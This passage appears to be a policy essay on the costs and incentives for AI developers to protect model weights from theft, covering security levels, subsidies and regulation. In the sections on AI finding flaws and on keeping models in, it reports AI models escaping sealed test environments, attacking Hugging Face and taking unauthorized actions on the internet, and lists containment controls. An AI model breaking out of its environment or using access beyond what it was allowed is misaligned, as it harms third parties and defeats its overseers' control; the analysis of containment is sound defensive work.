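The true cost is almost certainly much smaller. During the delay, the company can keep selling its existing models, continue smaller-scale research, and use the idle chips to serve customers or run experiments. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Their estimate doesn't cover sales, but a delay that barely slows research may not reduce sales much either.

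A developer has good commercial reasons, apart from any concern for the public, to delay its next model until the model can be protected from theft. Nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet. If the model would speed up AI research, it is the kind a well-equipped competitor would most want to steal, so the developer should have its security in place before training finishes.

Anthropic also has reason to fear its own government. In June 2026, the company suspended access to two of its models after the Commerce Department restricted them. If another order stopped all of its sales for two weeks, Anthropic would lose about $2.6 billion in revenue. If the delay cost $300 million, it would pay for itself by lowering the chance of such an order by about 12 percentage points. A serious theft, or a model that broke out of its test environment and attacked someone, could easily lead to such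 an order.

The delay may also encourage competitors to slow down, in which case Anthropic would lose less by waiting. If they don't, the delay gives them six weeks to catch up. Anthropic had already written that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities, and gave this as one reason it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing AI development. EconoTimes reported the delay alongside a proposal from OpenAI for limits tied to human capabilities.

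These readings are plausible, but anyone can find a commercial motive for nearly any decision after the fact. The delay is unusual because, unlike the defenses against distillation or Google's rebuilt network, it followed no visible loss. Anthropic held back its most important project because of something that might happen. As a public benefit corporation, it may simply have put outsiders' safety ahead of some profit.

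Anthropic's trial of isolated research systems is a similar case. Cutting researchers off from the internet helps most against states, whose thefts may cost the owner little. A profit-seeking company might still pay for a prototype in case the threat to its business grew. So far Anthropic has paid for the trial but not for moving its research onto isolated systems, which would cost much more.

The delay also doesn't show how much Anthropic will sacrifice to stop states from stealing its models, because the company is using the time for alignment as well as security. What it builds before January will be better evidence. Better monitoring of its own models and faster repair of known flaws would protect its sales as well as the public. Moving its best weights to an isolated network, by contrast, would slow its researchers every day and mostly benefit people who aren't shareholders.

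## What could move the limit

In the worked example, moving from SL3 to SL4 costs the company $4 billion a year and saves it $3.4 billion, so a fairly small change could make the move worthwhile. The company could have more to lose, thieves could get better at stealing, or protection could get cheaper. The table shows how much each would have to change if everything else stayed the same.

| Change | Amount that would make SL4 pay for itself |
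|---|---|
| The owner loses more from every kind of theft | 18 percent more |
| Rivals and criminals get better at beating SL3, but not SL4 | Their yearly chance of success at SL3 rises from 8 percent to just over 9 percent |
| SL4 gets cheaper | 15 percent cheaper |
| SL4 brings another benefit, such as a subsidy or a contract | $600 million a year |

These changes look small because the example's invented numbers put the company close to the point where SL4 pays for itself. If SL4 cost $10 billion a year, the company's losses would have to nearly triple to justify it.

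### If models keep getting more valuable

A company whose sales double has about twice as much to lose to a rival with the same model. In the example, doubling every loss would make SL4 worth $6.8 billion a year to the company, well above its price. The loss could grow faster than sales if models do more of the developer's own research, because a well-equipped thief could then use the stolen model to keep up with the developer as well as sell it. A model that the developer uses only for research is also easier to isolate.

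Spending on security has grown along with the companies. Jeffrey Ladish recalled that in 2022 he was one of two people on Anthropic's security team, both part-time. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen people and expected to double soon.

Leading AI developers haven't moved far up RAND's security scale. Ladish guessed in 2024 that most of them were between SL2 and SL3, and almost three years later reviewers put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, though both companies had grown enormously in the meantime. As thieves get better, a company has to keep improving just to stay at the same level.

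The prize is growing for states too, and sometimes much faster than the owner's loss. On December 6, 2026, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. (Mehta describes the progress more strongly, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic had already developed software that could break certain encryption standards.)

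An intelligence service with a method for breaking encryption could read messages it had been collecting for years. A company could hardly sell the method, so it would lose few sales if the method were stolen, though the government might react harshly.

A more valuable model could also make its developer a higher priority for state attackers. Suppose the company's losses double and it buys SL4, but a leading state now makes the company a top target and uses an OC5 operation, which SL4 isn't meant to stop. If the state has a 60 percent chance of success against SL3 and a 55 percent chance against SL4, it will probably get the model either way. The upgrade is still a good investment because it saves the company $5.5 billion a year, $5 billion of it by reducing losses to rivals and criminals.

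Growth alone could therefore bring developers to SL4, but by then the public may need SL5.

### When AI finds the flaws

AI can find security flaws that a thief can use or an owner can fix, so it affects both the attacker's effort and the price of protection. Experts and lawmakers warned of both effects at a congressional hearing in June 2026, according to IANS's *AI cyber risks, China concerns dominate US hearing* (2026).

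Unknown flaws used to be expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million per flaw, depending on the product. They also cite a 2017 estimate that a flaw stays secret for an average of 6.9 years after someone first learns to exploit it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models avoided those prices. During a test of their hacking skills, they used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and tools. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on July 16, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible.

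Cheaper flaws help gangs more than intelligence services, which could raise the commercial limit. In the example, if AI raised the chance of theft by rivals and criminals from 8 to 10 percent at SL3, and SL4 still cut it to 3 percent, moving to SL4 would save the company $4.4 billion a year. The company would then buy SL4 to stop gangs, and the public would also get some extra protection from states.

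Developers are using the same abilities for defense. Since creating Mythos Preview, Anthropic has had its models look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests AI. By August 2026, it was also having unreleased models try to break out of the software that separates those environments from other machines, so engineers could fix the weaknesses the models found. Software reviews changes to the company's infrastructure code before they take effect.

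The developer probably benefits first from a new model, because it can use the model before anyone else. Hersman (2026) recounts in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that Anthropic slowed the release of a Mythos model in the spring because its hacking abilities were so hazardous. During such a delay, the developer can search its own systems for flaws that thieves would find later. The advantage ends once thieves get a similar model, so the developer needs to fix the flaws before then. It also has to wait for suppliers to fix theirs.

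When defenders find flaws faster, states that stockpile them have to replace them more often, but cheaper discovery can offset the expense. Suppose a state keeps 20 working flaws and spends $1 million to find each one. If a flaw lasts 6.9 years, the state has to replace about three a year, for $2.9 million. If defenders using AI cut a flaw's life to one year, the state has to replace all 20 every year. But if AI also cuts the cost of finding each flaw to $100,000, the replacements cost $2 million a year, $0.9 million less than before.

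A state can also use methods that don't depend on software, such as bribing an engineer or tampering with a hardware shipment. The 2026 evidence gives little reason to expect AI to make protection against states cheap, although it may well make software much safer in the long run.

### Keeping the models in

Developers now also have reason to secure their networks against their own models. On August 31, 2026, Anthropic wrote that besides theft, it had to contend with "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems." A month earlier it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computers during tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute then reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in one of the institute's own tests.

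A breakout adds to the losses a company can see, because people whose computers the AI model attacks may notice, complain and sue. Some of the controls that prevent breakouts also hinder thieves.

| Control | Effect on a model trying to break out | Effect on a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Block outgoing traffic by default | Cuts off its route to the internet | Makes copied weights harder to send out |
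| Give fewer accounts standing access | Leaves fewer accounts to misuse | Leaves fewer accounts worth stealing |
| Make internal services verify each other | Makes it harder to pose as another program | Makes it harder to move between systems |
| Watch each machine for unexpected activity | May expose the attempt | May expose the intrusion |
| Halt a model that probes its test environment | Stops the attempt and alerts a person | Little, unless the thief is using the model |
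| Fix training tasks that reward cheating | Makes it less inclined to break rules | None |
| Shield rooms, vet staff and check suppliers | Little | Closes routes that states use |

If better network controls cost $500 million a year and prevented $300 million in losses from theft and $400 million from breakouts, neither benefit alone would justify the cost, but the two together would. Anthropic put many of the controls that serve both purposes in place before the July incidents, partly because its staff were using so many AI agents, so the motive to prevent breakouts had probably already begun to affect its spending.

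The overlap could matter most for insiders. A capable model working inside the company resembles the sophisticated insider that Anthropic's August risk report left out of scope, since it has authorized access and may have detailed information about the company's systems. A company that can contain such a model has made some progress toward containing an employee who works for a foreign government. But the employee can also carry a drive out of the building or describe a training method to an outsider in person.

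Containing models can also use up money and attention without protecting the weights. Anthropic's July incidents happened in an outside tester's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic said it had largely relied on a single layer of defense in such tests when it needed several. Sealing those environments protects other companies from the model, but it doesn't stop a thief from stealing weights stored elsewhere.

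A single security budget can buy some extra protection against theft by states, mostly by making it harder to get data out of the network. It won't pay for the shielded buildings and background checks that SL4 and SL5 also require.

### Help with the bill

A government could pay for security measures that the profit motive doesn't justify, or make them cheaper. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, wants the government to share classified threat assessments and its security expertise with AI companies. Hersman argues for an AI threat fusion center, which would combine different organizations' intelligence about threats. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) says that Washington must treat the labs' security as its own responsibility, "not a private business decision."

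Good intelligence about attackers lets a company get more protection for the same money. In the earlier example, a state had ten ways to steal the weights, and closing each one cost $400 million. If an intelligence agency told the company that the state was prepared to use only three of them, the company could close those first, for $1.2 billion. The state might then prepare another route, so the agency would have to keep watching.

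Some of this cooperation has begun. On December 8, 2026, the NSA said it was working with AI companies to defend them against foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and people (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026).

Public money could cover the rest of the gap. In the worked example, a subsidy of slightly more than $600 million a year would persuade the company to buy SL4 and would spare everyone else about $89 billion a year in expected losses. SL5 would take a subsidy of about $13.7 billion, which on these numbers would still be well worth it for the public. But a government can't easily check a company's true costs and might pay for security the company would have bought anyway.

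The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2025) told the US government that public research could fill gaps that companies overlook, including in model security. A company that invents a cheaper way to guard weights has little reason to develop it for its competitors, even if the public would gain. The SL5 Task Force's published draft lowers a similar development cost by letting developers start from one design instead of each working out their own.

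The government could also buy AI services only from secure developers. Companies care about that business. In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described them pitching safety ideas to keep getting federal contracts. In the example, a contract that required SL4 would give the company enough incentive to reach it if the contract brought in more than $600 million a year in profit. The requirement wouldn't affect a developer that could do without the government's business, and a developer might secure only the copy it ran for the government.

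Insurers, courts and corporate customers could add pressure of their own.

### Making protection compulsory

Neuberger wants developers to face requirements as well as incentives. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a think tank, recommended that the government work with companies to raise security requirements for AI labs and data centers. It also wanted secure facilities built faster.

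Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that the law should set a minimum. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed requiring companies that develop advanced AI to have strong standards for protecting weights, test their defenses regularly and work with the government against major attackers.

A company can lose business by spending on security, so it might ask for a rule requiring measures that it wouldn't take alone. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and he expected any company that spent that much to fall behind competitors that didn't. Suppose that $1.5 billion of the $4 billion cost of SL4 in the example is profit lost to less careful competitors. If every competitor had to reach SL4, the company would pay $2.5 billion to save $3.4 billion, so it would gain from the rule, though foreign developers outside the law could still undercut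 it.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) set out what such a law might contain. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to:

- run a security program that can withstand both outsiders and insiders, scaled to the harm a theft could do;
- describe the program publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request;
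- attack their own systems regularly and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them;
- report the theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days of discovering it.

The proposal doesn't specify a RAND level, so its effect would depend on how strictly the agency interpreted it. If "insiders" included sophisticated ones, Anthropic would have to do more than its August risk report said it was doing. The duty to report thefts would help only with thefts that companies discover.

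Some weaker rules are already in force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights. It doesn't require any particular level of protection, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far below the $600 million a year that would change the company's decision in the example. Amodei describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws too.

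The European Union's AI Act requires more. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to give the models and their physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales, or $1.5 billion for a company that sells $50 billion a year. A fine that large would justify SL4 in the example if regulators decided that "adequate" meant SL4, but the law doesn't define it that way.

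The main federal program in the United States is currently voluntary. An executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to set up arrangements for dealing with frontier models. The law firm Skadden's summary, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), says these include classified testing and up to 30 days of government access before a model's release. Skadden thought the program could become a basis for stronger oversight.

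### What the government might want in return

An agency that helps guard a laboratory also learns what the laboratory can do, and may try to stop some of its work. VandeHei reported that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause their work on encryption after hearing about their progress. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays a comparison of the NSA's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime," and says the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

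The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology." But DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. People have reason to be suspicious, since the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

Amodei, who wants the government's help against spies, also warns that powerful AI in the wrong hands could be the ultimate tool of autocracy. In its framework, Anthropic suggests ways to limit an agency's power over model releases, such as making it go to court before imposing penalties. Similar limits could apply to security help. An agency could inspect a company's security and share warnings without getting a say in its research. Those roles would be harder to separate if the government owned the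 data center.

Government vetting would also exclude some foreign staff. If a clearance rule removed 5 percent of a company's researchers, and they were as productive as their colleagues, Tadepalli's model of research progress implies that the company's research would slow by about 3 percent. Losing a few exceptional people could slow it much more. A company could require clearances only for the small group with direct access to the weights, but it can't as easily withhold its methods from the researchers who use them.

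### Brundage's answer to the fatalists

Given these costs, some people conclude that developers should stop trying to keep the strongest states out. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, calls them "security doomers." In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he accepts much of their argument, including that a company can't accept a measure that halves the speed of its research or drives its staff to a competitor, and that requiring clearances for everyone at American AI companies isn't viable.

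He proposes protecting fewer things very well. He would concentrate on weights because he expects that guarding most algorithmic secrets would cost too much. A data center could allow only approved kinds of questions and answers through its cables, limit how much data passes each day, and require several people to agree before any weights leave.

Brundage compares weights to the private keys that protect internet commerce. Some of those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, but their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them. He also points to nuclear weapons, which governments have to keep both usable and safe from theft.

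The comparison with keys is only partly convincing, because a company can lock a key in a small device that performs a few simple operations, while a popular model runs on thousands of chips and constantly sends out text. Limits on outgoing data work best for models that a developer uses sparingly, and Brundage says that only some models need this much protection.

The plan also leaves methods exposed just as they have become a large part of what a developer could lose. Brundage replies that methods are valuable only to someone with the computing hardware to use them, and that having the best weights is what matters in the end. This is reassuring if the thief has few chips, but much less so if the thief is a well-equipped foreign developer.

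Brundage aims to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. If a state could build an equivalent model for $2 billion, stealing one would save it at most $2 billion plus the value of the time it gained. But a state that can't get enough chips may be unable to build one at any price, so it would still be willing to spend heavily to steal one. IAPS expects foreign actors to target private AI companies more as export controls restrict what those actors can buy.

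Brundage's most practical argument is for sharing costs. He wants governments and philanthropists to fund confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it, and he wants governments to offer chipmakers tax credits for making it work with full-sized models. He also wants free, well-documented software that lets employees use and retrain a model without being able to copy it. Every developer could adopt these tools, and companies with fewer security engineers would gain the most.

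If shared tools cut the cost of SL4 by slightly more than 15 percent, the company in the example would buy it without a subsidy or a law. Brundage admits that nobody knows how far the cost of protecting weights could fall, and wants companies to run pilots and share the results. Anthropic could begin by publishing how much productivity its researchers lost in its trial of isolated systems.
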